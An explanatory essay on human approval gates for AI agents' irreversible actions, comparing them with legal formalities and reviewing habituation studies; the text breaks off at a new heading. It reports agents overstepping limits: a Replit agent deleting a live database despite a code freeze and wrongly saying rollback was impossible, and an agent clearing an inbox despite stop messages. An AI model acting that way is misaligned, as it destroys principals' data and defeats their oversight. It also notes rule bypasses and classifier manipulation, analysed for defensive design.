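# What human approval gates before irreversible agent actions are for

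## What an approval gate is and when an action cannot be undone

An approval gate is a point at which software holds back an AI agent's action until an approver permits it. Developers place gates before actions with consequences, such as running a command on a computer, deleting records, sending a message or paying money. The law has older requirements like this. A will usually needs witnesses and some contracts need a signature, and lawyers have long argued about what such requirements accomplish. To answer the same question about approval gates, we need to know how they work and what makes an action irreversible.

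An agent is a language model connected to tools. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use the word only for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as writing files or sending messages, and not for chatbots that only answer. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to run it with. A call to a mail function, for instance, gives an address, a subject line and a body. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. An approval gate sits between the call and its execution. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. The approver decides at the gate whether the call runs, and is often the principal, sometimes a colleague, and in some newer systems another AI model.

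### The parts of a gate

An approval gate needs a way to select which calls to stop. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, uses rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad rule against a program therefore blocks even a call that a narrower rule would allow. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a slightly different arrangement, with deny rules first, then allow rules, and a human to decide on calls that neither covers. They sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do.

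Whether an action needs approval can also depend on circumstances. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends combining the type of operation with signals such as the time of day, the source of the request and recent anomalies. It warns against letting a language model classify requests by risk if that model has read the same untrusted content as the agent, since a hostile document could lead it to mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

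Approval gates differ in what they show the approver. Anthropic's example of a Claude Code prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the exact command, `npm test`. On one of Amazon's agent services, the simplest gate passes the function's name and input values to an application, which asks the user a yes-or-no question. For important decisions, AWS wants reviewers to see more than the action itself, including the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences, presented so that the key factors stand out.

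Claude Code's prompt offers up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews later actions; and no. On most prompts the approver can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. A comment on a no reaches the model as the reason for the refusal, but a comment on a yes reaches it only after the action has run. If an approver types "yes, but check the address first", the action runs before the model receives that instruction.

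The release is a small piece of program logic. Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*, a page for developers who build on the same software, describes a function that receives the tool's name and inputs and must return either allow or deny. AWS describes a version for slower decisions, where the approver may work in another department. The workflow pauses and issues a token to an approval application, which presents the decision to the reviewer and, once the reviewer has answered, returns the token with a signal of success or failure. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

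Finally, AWS asks for a record of the reviewer's identity, the times of the notice and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The approval application has to log part of this itself because it holds the credentials and answers the workflow on the reviewer's behalf.

### One action, a plan or a standing permission

An approval can cover a single call with its stated values, as with `npm test`. It can also cover a plan, where the agent lists the steps it intends to take, the approver accepts the list, and the agent works through it without stopping. Approving a plan reduces interruptions, but the approver agrees to steps whose details may not exist yet. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that new sub-goals emerge while an agent works and that the agent has to replan when circumstances change. They make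 this argument against fixed, advance authorization in general, but it also applies to plans, since the agent's eventual calls may differ from the list the approver read.

A standing permission authorizes a whole class of actions in advance. When an approver picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project, but approval to modify files lapses when the session ends. Claude Code offers the lasting option only where the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. This is a sensible precaution because the breadth of a rule is hard to judge by eye. `git log *` covers one subcommand of the version-control program git, while `git *` covers every git command. `devbox run *` also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files, although the rule appears to permit only the use of one development tool. AWS observes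 that with standing grants, people exercise judgment when they grant permission rather than when the action occurs. It wants each grant to be revocable and tied to a specific command, parameter shape or resource.

Most products mix these levels. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026, including the coding agents Cursor and Codex and the general-purpose agent Manus. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users limit what it can reach, and 14 accept written policies. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asks by default before running commands or modifying files, and users accept 93% of the prompts. Reading and searching files needs no approval. Other modes change these defaults, and one skips the prompts, though deny rules still block actions in that mode. For agents in general, AWS suggests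 letting read-only operations run freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders.

### Telling an agent to ask first

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Replit's service writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) reported matching rounded figures.

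Lemkin had given the agent an instruction but had no approval gate. His instruction could influence what the model wrote next, but no software checked whether he had agreed to a call before it reached the database. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze," he wrote of such services, in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

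SaaStr blames the deletion on development work and live customer data sharing one database. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute it to settings that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which several reports repeated, is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions.

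Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode for planning without touching the code. Replit's documentation now describes a production database for each published app, separate from the one its owner uses during development. This separation keeps live data out of the agent's reach during development, which is a stronger safeguard than requiring the agent to ask permission before touching it. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

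An instruction can also disappear from an agent's working context. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Summer Yue, who had told a personal agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed earlier parts of the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began clearing the inbox and continued even as she sent messages telling it to stop.

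Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code. The software enforces the permission rules, while instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the software allows. Wang and colleagues compare written policies that only the model interprets to asking the agent "to promise to behave". Enforced rules can also have gaps. For example, a Claude Code rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not block the same operation written as `git -C . push`. Anthropic cautions that such rules are not a security boundary around a program and directs users who need one to a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is written.

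### Degrees of irreversibility

Lemkin at first believed the agent's output, which stated that rollback was impossible in this case, but he later tried the rollback and recovered his data. For practical purposes, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take more money, effort or time than the principal would accept. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree that depends on who can restore the earlier state, how soon, and with how much money and effort.

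Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. From these they build five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
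|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing; the action changes no outside state | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back the saved state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, reaches a state the principal accepts | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
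| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act without explicit authorization |

Deleting a private file that has a backup belongs near the top of this table, but even there, undoing the deletion can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from a saved copy after someone else had edited them, they erased that person's edit in every trial. The longer people keep working after a backup is made, the more work restoring it can erase.

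A production database, the one a live service runs on, may also have a backup, but the time needed to recover it matters more. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that an agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a company serving car rental firms, in about nine seconds. The company recovered the data after about 30 hours of disruption. A classification based only on the final state of the database would leave out those hours.

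Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The right classification depends on the email. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but not a salary list sent to the wrong person.

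A bank may be able to stop a transfer before it settles. Afterwards the money is in somebody else's account, and its return depends on the recipient, the banks or a court. Zhai and colleagues class a settled transaction as irreversible, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary applications. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that such effects are hard to undo because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism.

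Publishing a secret is the clearest case of an action that cannot be undone, because restoring a backup does not make people forget what they have read. The owner of a leaked password can change it to limit further harm, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked medical record or unpublished design.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same gradation as a number. The system searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed call and scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence that a human author has assigned to that entry. A compensating step scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss, such as a cancellation fee. If neither exists, the score is 0. The sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses any call below 0.80. A cancellation with full confidence and a loss of 0.3 would score 0.7, so the system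 would refuse the call. Refusing every call that is hard to undo can also worsen an agent's results. In simulated customer-service work, this veto improved average task results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger models often did worse with it.

The ratings rest on judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, placing 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

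### An invoice for €18,400

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent receives an invoice for €18,400 from a supplier whose bank account has recently changed. It proposes a payment to the new account, and the call stops at a gate. The company is the principal, and its finance manager is the approver. The screen shows the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject".

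The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may have sent the company false details in the supplier's name. The agent's call would look the same in both cases, and the company cannot retrieve the money by itself once the payment settles. If the finance manager clicks "Approve", the software will release the payment and log a name and a time, but it is not clear what else the click would achieve.

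## What legal formalities are for

A formality is a required way of doing a legal act, such as signing a deed. Formalities take time and money, and they sometimes defeat the wishes of the people who have to follow them. From 1677, English law required at least three witnesses for a will of land. *Formalizing Gratuitous and Contractual Transfers* (Hirsch, 2014) quotes the judge Lord Mansfield, who said in 1757 that the required form had blocked far more honest wills than dishonest ones.

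Anyone who defends a formality therefore has to say what good it does. *Gifts, Bargains, and Form* (Baron, 1989) cites the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy's short answer that the people involved should know what they are doing and a judge should be able to tell afterwards what they did. Both aims make sense for the finance manager's click on "Approve", but they are too broad to test.

### Two articles from 1941

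Lawyers still rely on two articles from 1941 that divide these aims more finely. The articles, which don't cite each other, are Lon Fuller's *Consideration and Form*, on contracts, and Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson's *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers*, mainly on wills.

Fuller started from the common law's refusal to enforce most promises made for nothing in return. A buyer who promises €5,000 for a car has to pay, but an uncle who promises his niece €5,000 as a present usually does not. Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, a chapter in a free online law textbook, reprints the passage in which Fuller sorts the reasons for this refusal. Witnesses may lie about such promises or misremember them, and people often make them on impulse. Both objections concern how the uncle made the promise, so a ceremony such as putting it under seal can address them. Another objection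 is that gifts matter too little to the economy to justify a court's time. A ceremony can't address that objection, because it concerns the promise itself. Approval gates have the same limit, since a careful, well-recorded approval can improve how a company decides to pay an invoice but can't make a false invoice genuine.

Fuller identified three functions of legal formalities: evidentiary, cautionary and channeling. Gulliver and Tilson also listed three: ritual, evidentiary and protective. Both lists include the evidentiary function, which is to leave reliable proof. Fuller's cautionary function is to make people think before they act, and Gulliver and Tilson's protective function is to guard a person making a will against pressure and fraud.

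The ritual and channeling functions overlap. Fuller's channeling function is to provide a simple outward test of whether someone intended a promise to be enforceable. In Gulliver and Tilson's ritual function, a ceremony impresses people with the significance of their words, which justifies a court in treating those words as deliberate and final. Hirsch equates the ritual function with channeling, whereas *Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution* (Glover, 2014) equates it with the cautionary function. Both readings have some merit, since the ceremony is supposed to affect the speaker and inform the court.

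In 1975 John Langbein, a scholar of wills, used "channeling" to mean standardization. Almost all wills are written, signed and witnessed in much the same way, so courts can process them quickly. Hirsch calls the label confusing because Fuller had meant something else by it. Glover separates the two ideas and calls Fuller's idea "signaling". He argues that a single person can signal a final decision by using the form, but courts get uniform documents only if everyone has to use it. Scholars of wills now usually list evidentiary, channeling, cautionary (or ritual) and protective functions, as *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) does, and readers have to check which meaning of "channeling" an author intends.

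Plainer names avoid the muddle:

- **Deliberation** is making a person think before acting. It is Fuller's cautionary function.
- **Evidence** is leaving reliable proof of what someone decided and who decided it.
- **Marking intent** is separating a final decision from a draft or proposal. It covers Fuller's channeling and the part of Gulliver and Tilson's ritual that informs the court.
- **Protection** is guarding the person who decides against deception, pressure and forgery.

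Standardization in Langbein's sense is a side benefit for whoever has to process the documents.

### What goes wrong without each function

Guaranteeing somebody else's debt is a good example of a decision that needs deliberation. The guarantor pays nothing at the time and may never have to pay, so it is easy to agree without thinking about the sum until the lender demands it. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Formal Requirements*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, this is why the law requires a written declaration from the guarantor, since writing makes people think about what they are agreeing to. Continental legal systems go further with promises of gifts and require a notary. A person making a will has to get a document drafted, find witnesses and bring everyone together, and Glover points out that this leaves time to reconsider.

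A formality can lose this effect if somebody else completes it in advance. The Canadian legal website Slaw quotes a court as saying that applying a seal "must be a conscious and deliberate act." Signing a printed form that already contains the words "signed, sealed and delivered" may not be enough, because the signer may never have thought about sealing it.

The need for evidence is greatest with wills, because the person who best knew what was intended has died. In the 1676 English case *Cole v. Mordaunt*, a man had left a written will with large gifts to charity, and witnesses falsely swore that he had later revoked it orally in favor of his wife. Baron reports that the case prompted at least one amendment to the bill that became the Statute of Frauds, the 1677 act that required signatures and witnesses. Honest witnesses can also be wrong, because memories fade and people tend to recall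 events in ways that suit them or their friends. A written will preserves the words, and the signature gives experts a sample of handwriting to compare.

Langbein illustrated the difficulty of telling what someone intends with the remark "I want you to have the house when I'm gone," which may be a gift, a plan or a kind thing to say to a relative. Without a required form, a court also has to guess which of a person's notes and half-finished drafts they had settled on. The parties to a deal can have the same difficulty before any court is involved, when one thinks they have agreed and the other thinks they are still negotiating. Older ceremonies made the moment of commitment visible. Open Casebook's *Gifts* describes how an owner in early common law transferred land by handing over a clod of dirt or a twig from it.

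Protection usually comes from witnesses, and the law has often required that they gain nothing under the will. Without witnesses, a carer could press a sick man to sign a will in the carer's favor, or forge his signature after his death. Gulliver and Tilson had doubts about this function. They thought it mattered mainly for the dying. Other people who sign under pressure can revoke the will later, or challenge a gift in court. Gulliver and Tilson also thought that courts had used the protective rules to strike down wills with nothing suspicious about them.

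Protection matters more at an approval gate for irreversible actions than it did in either article. Gulliver and Tilson could discount it because most victims had a remedy afterwards, but a finance manager who approves a payment to a fraudster may have none.

One formality can perform several functions. A witness, for example, can deter a forger and later testify about the signing. Hirsch considers the functions complementary and sees no need to balance them against each other. Still, a formality can perform some of them and not others. Someone who signs a long contract without reading it has shown an intention to be bound and left evidence of it, but has deliberated very little.

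### When circumstances do the work of a form

Fuller argued that a legal form is less necessary the more the situation already supplies what the form would add. He called such circumstances "natural formality". Two companies that have haggled over a price for a week hardly need a seal to show they are serious. Likewise, someone who hands a watch to a friend feels the loss as it happens. Philip Mechem, who wrote about gifts in 1926, called this the "wrench of delivery" and thought it would make even a hasty giver pause.

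Hirsch builds a situational theory on this idea. American law ties its forms to legal categories. A contract for goods worth $500 or more needs a signed writing, while a short-term contract for services needs none, however large the sum. A contract for shares needs none either, but a contract for land always does. Hirsch finds these distinctions arbitrary because the problems of proof and intention are the same in each case. He would instead ask about the circumstances:

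- Can the people involved still testify?
- How much time will pass before anyone has to reconstruct the facts?
- How complicated are the terms?
- Is the person deciding ill or otherwise easy to pressure?

On this view, a quick, simple sale between two healthy traders needs almost no formality, but a complicated will that strangers may have to carry out in thirty years needs to be in writing, with a ceremony and probably a lawyer.

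A legal formality can also stay the same while circumstances change. When Parliament passed the Statute of Frauds, courts did not let the parties to a dispute testify, so a document was often the only good evidence. England and the American states dropped that rule in the nineteenth century. The parties could then give their own accounts under cross-examination, but much of the statute's writing requirement survived in America.

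The type of tool is the nearest thing an approval gate has to a legal category. A rule that stops every payment and lets every file edit through resembles the American rule for goods and services. If the agent proposes to pay €18,400 to an account that the company has used every month for six years, the function and the amount are the same as in the suspicious invoice, but there is much less need for protection. If a user types the exact command that the agent should run, the user has already expressed that intention, and asking them to confirm it adds little.

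However, a fraudster may be able to imitate the circumstances of a routine payment, for example by copying a supplier's letterhead and sending the invoice on the usual day. Software should therefore rely on facts that the sender can't control, such as the company's own payment history.

### Should anyone be made to use a form?

Posner (1996), in *Norms, Formalities, and the Statute of Frauds*, doubts that most of Fuller's functions justify compulsory forms. As Hirsch sets out the argument, two companies that want a court to enforce their agreement can say so, and if they want better proof, they can write it down. They bear the losses from a misunderstanding themselves, so they can decide how much formality is worthwhile. Posner suggests that companies with a long relationship may leave a contract unwritten because they would rather have no enforcement than an expensive lawsuit with an unpredictable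 result.

Posner makes an exception for invented agreements, which harm people who never agreed to anything. From this he derives the test that a good formality is easy for an honest person to perform and hard for a wrongdoer to imitate. Clicking "Approve" is easy for the finance manager, but the fraudster doesn't need to imitate the click, because he can use a convincing invoice to get the manager to make it. A phone call to the supplier, on a number that the company already had, would do better. It takes an honest company a few minutes, and the fraudster would have to control the supplier's phone to defeat it.

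Hirsch has two replies to Posner. The first is that people may make a gift or a will only once or twice in their lives, so they can't be expected to know which forms are worth the trouble. The second concerns finality. If somebody in a negotiation says, "This is my final word," that sentence could be part of the bargaining. Adding "and I mean it" doesn't help, because the same doubt applies to those words and to any others the speaker adds. Hirsch draws here on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied words that perform an act instead of describing one, such as "I do" at a wedding. Words can perform an act only where people already accept a procedure that gives them that effect.

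The regress shows that people need some accepted sign of finality, but it doesn't show that the law has to supply one. Hirsch accepts that custom can supply that sign where people deal often, and gives the handshake as an example. Posner's position is therefore strong for experienced traders but weaker for everyone else.

People who work with AI agents have no equally settled custom. A user may write "looks good" to an agent as praise for a draft or as permission to send it, and the model has to infer which. If the user announces that only the word "go" counts as permission, the model still has to keep that rule in its context and interpret each later "go". Summer Yue's agent, for example, lost her instruction to wait when its software condensed the conversation. A gate avoids these problems because software outside the conversation releases the call only when the user performs one particular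 act, whatever else the user says.

### Are people really so careless?

Baron objects to the psychological assumptions scholars use to justify legal formalities. She argues that they justify deliberation by assuming that people give their property away too readily, but justify evidence and protection by assuming that people are greedy and will lie or bully to get more. These assumptions are hard to reconcile. Gulliver and Tilson offered no source for their statement that people are often careless in conversation.

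Baron contrasts these assumptions with studies of kidney donors. Of the people who could have volunteered a kidney, 57% did. Among donors, 61% appeared to have known at once that they would give, without conscious deliberation. Few had significant regrets or reported direct pressure from their families. If people can decide immediately to donate an organ and rarely regret it, making them stop and think may not improve their decisions.

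This evidence does not amount to an objection to approval gates. Donors understood roughly what they were giving and to whom, and many felt an obligation to their family that settled the matter. An approver may not know what an unfamiliar command does, and a strong feeling about it would not help. Still, the studies are a good reason not to measure deliberation by how long it takes. A quick answer can be sound, so a gate's designers need to find out whether the pause improves any decisions.

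Baron also doubts that lawmakers introduced the old forms for the reasons that scholars now give. The English Statute of Wills of 1540 required a written will but no signature or witnesses. Parliament passed it mainly to give landowners back the power to leave land by will, which an earlier act had removed. When an English court settled in 1890 that a gift requires delivery, its judges relied on medieval precedent and did not discuss functions. Baron allows that the forms may perform these functions anyway. Given this history, evidence of a form's function has to come from its effects, and the same is true of an approval prompt, whatever its developers intended.

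### Four questions for a gate

Each function gives a question to ask about a gate, along with a sign that would count as a good answer.

| Function | Question | Sign that the gate performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Does the gate make the approver think about this action? | Approvers catch harmful proposals that they would otherwise have let through |
| Evidence | Can somebody who was not there establish who approved what? | The record alone settles whether a given person approved a given action |
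| Marking intent | Does one act separate the agent's proposal from the principal's decision? | The action runs only after that act, and the approver knows what the act will release |
| Protection | Does the gate guard the approver against deception, pressure and forgery? | An outsider or the agent can neither give the approval nor control what the approver sees |

The sign for deliberation is demanding because a click is weak evidence that the person thought first. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) notes that people commonly move quickly through consent screens and pay limited attention to the terms. Earlier designers proposed adding a little resistance at important moments. A test with deliberately faulty proposals could show whether resistance at a gate leads to thought or only to an extra click.

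*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives a more exact standard for evidence. A record answers a yes-or-no question about a particular event if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record's contents. If two different histories would leave the same record, no procedure can tell them apart. The log in the invoice example holds a name and a time, so it can show that somebody using the finance manager's account approved something at 14:05. It can't show whether the screen displayed the new account number or the old one, because the entry would be the same either way.

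A gate may do well on one question and badly on another. In the invoice example, the two buttons mark intent clearly, since the payment waits until somebody presses "Approve". But they don't show that the account details came from a fraudster.

### Where the comparison strains

A will without its required form is normally void. Glover describes a married couple, Hellen and Vasil Pavlinko, who spoke little English and mistakenly signed each other's matching wills. In 1959 a Pennsylvania court held Vasil's will invalid, although nobody disputed what the couple had wanted. Some American states now let courts excuse such errors. Courts can do this because a will transfers no property until the law gives it effect. A deletion takes effect whether or not it was authorized. Jason Lemkin had forbidden changes without his permission, but the agent deleted the database anyway. A missing approval can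 make an action wrongful but can't undo it, so a gate has to block the action until someone approves it.

An approval can also take effect in software without settling whether the company has legally bound itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an approval given in Slack, the workplace chat service, changes what an agent can access, but its legal effect is uncertain and it is weaker evidence.

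Formalities can affect people even when legal validity does not depend on them. *Bound* (Emens, 2025) studies "contracts" that their signers typically do not intend to be legally binding. Some people write them with themselves to support a change they want to make in their lives. If a signature can strengthen a private resolution, having to approve an agent's action may also focus the approver's mind, even if no court would void the action without that approval.

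Strict requirements also do less harm at an approval gate than in law. When a court rejects a defective will, the person who made it is usually dead and can't sign another. Critics of the Statute of Frauds say that strict forms encourage dishonest people to escape from real agreements, according to Open Casebook's *More About Formalism*. When a gate blocks a payment for lack of approval, the software can request it again. The company may lose an hour or an early-payment discount, but the delay does serious harm only when the action is urgent.

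Another difference is whose idea the act was. The uncle who promises his niece €5,000 had the idea himself, and the form makes him consider whether he really wants to do it. The agent proposed that the finance manager pay €18,400 to a new account, based on a document from somebody else. A pause is enough for the uncle because he only needs time to consult his own wishes. The finance manager also needs facts about the account, which a pause doesn't provide, so deliberation at a gate depends on the information available there.

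The contrast is only partial, because lawyers usually draft wills and their clients sign what they receive. The Pavlinkos signed in front of their lawyer, who spoke their language, and his assistant. The ceremony was solemn enough, but they still signed the wrong documents.

Most people sign very few wills, but in one afternoon a coding agent can propose many actions that may need permission. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists file edits, commands, tests and network requests among such actions. Langbein argued that signatures lost some of their power to make people think once they became routine in petty transactions. A later scholar, quoted by Glover, replied that routine can strengthen a signature in another way, because when people sign everything they mean to be final, an unsigned paper looks unfinished. Both points can be true of approval prompts. Repetition may teach users exactly what the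 button does, which helps to mark intent, but it may also make them less likely to think before they press it.

Frequency also makes memory weaker evidence. Hirsch cites psychological research which found that memories of similar episodes interfere with one another, so a business person who makes deals all the time has trouble recalling any single one. Likewise, a finance manager who approves forty payments a day will probably remember nothing useful if somebody asks three months later about the supplier's new account, and the company will have to rely on whatever the software recorded.

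## Deliberation: does the gate make the approver stop and think?

An approval prompt can encourage thought in three ways. It interrupts the person's work, so the action no longer goes through routinely. It singles out one action, which suggests that this action matters more than the many that ran without approval. It also gives the person time to think, because the agent waits for an answer. Fuller, writing about the cautionary function, expected a seal to have much the same effect.

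Approval gates work best at making people stop and think when prompts are rare. Someone who has answered forty prompts in a day approves them out of habit. Another prompt no longer signals that an action is unusual, and the person answers without using the time it gives them to think.

### How people get used to warnings

Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps repeating. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe the usual explanation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. A person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it. The brain compares later warnings with that model, and if they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. This happens automatically, so telling people to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Time away from the warnings weakens the model, and attention partly recovers.

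Vance and colleagues first measured attention to the warnings directly, using brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and recovered only partly between days.

They then ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked apps on their own phones. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. At first they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%.

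These students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, and a coding agent can produce that many in a minute. They also knew the right answer, so ignorance can't explain the decline. But habituation may not be the whole explanation, because a student who installed a risky app and saw nothing bad happen had some reason to relax.

Habituation can also spread between messages that look alike. People who are used to dismissing a harmless notification pay less attention to a rare security warning that looks similar. A special gate for irreversible actions should therefore look different from routine prompts, such as the one for running a test suite.

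### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people deliberate at an approval gate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

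The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews calls in place of a person, blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that it had let through. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

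Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits habituation, but Anthropic does not say how it chose which prompt to replace, and testers late in a long session may also have been tired or in a hurry to finish.

Habituation during the session can explain only part of the result, since more than four out of five testers approved the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit from their own work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what it did. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans.

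### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers had no stake in the code and would still have been paid if the command had wiped the project. They could also reasonably assume that a company would not let a paid study do real damage.

Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that the experimental setting affects whether people heed a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a laboratory study in which 57 people met a security warning while logging into a bank's website. Some used their own passwords, and the others played a role with fake ones. Overall, 53% ignored the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. In another study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to complete the task. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a study of attention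 and habituation, likewise warns that people are more likely to take risks in an experiment than in daily life.

The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for developers working on their own code, though it is hard to say by how much. Even if a stake in the outcome raised the rate by 30 percentage points, which would be a large effect, developers would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

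Having nothing at stake also can't be the whole explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. These participants had no money or files at risk either, but those who decided on every action refused 59.6% of the ones that overreached.

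Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognize a dangerous command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had a reason to keep looking. Supervising was also their whole task, whereas for the testers, as for most users of coding agents, the approval prompt interrupted other work.

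Anthropic has some evidence from users with a real stake. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. It still shows that people sometimes approve actions that seriously damage things they care about.

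Stakes also vary among approvers. The finance manager in the invoice example isn't spending his own money, but he may have to answer for the loss. An approver in another department who handles requests for a team she barely knows may have little more at stake than the testers did.

### What an approval rate can't show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The difference doesn't establish that people think about plans and approve prompts without thinking, though that may be true.

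When nearly every proposal is harmless, even a careful approver accepts nearly all of them. If an agent sends 1,000 prompts and ten propose something harmful, a perfect approver accepts 990, or 99%. Someone who never reads the prompts accepts all 1,000. An approver who catches harmful actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, and refuses nothing else, accepts about 999. The three approval rates are within one percentage point of each other, although the first approver prevents all the harm and the second prevents none.

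The rejection rate for plans has a different problem, which is that many of the rejections are probably requests for revisions. There is usually more than one reasonable way to do a job, so a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, does too much or misses a requirement they forgot to mention. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent has not started. These requests show that the user read at least part of the plan, but not that they would notice one harmful step among twelve sensible ones.

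To measure deliberation, we need to know how often people refuse both harmful and harmless proposals. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but someone rejecting prompts at random at that rate would have caught as many. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as rarely, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so some of them were paying attention. After 50 prompts, the testers refused 5% of dangerous commands, which is close to the users' 3%.

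A trend in approval rates is ambiguous too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The size of the submissions hardly changed, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

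This could be habituation, or the reviewers could have learned that the agents' code was usually good. Yu and colleagues favor habituation because of the comments, arguing that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But an equally careful reviewer would also leave fewer comments on better code, because it has fewer faults to find. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Their evidence is consistent with habituation but can't distinguish it from earned trust.

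### What approvers say they do

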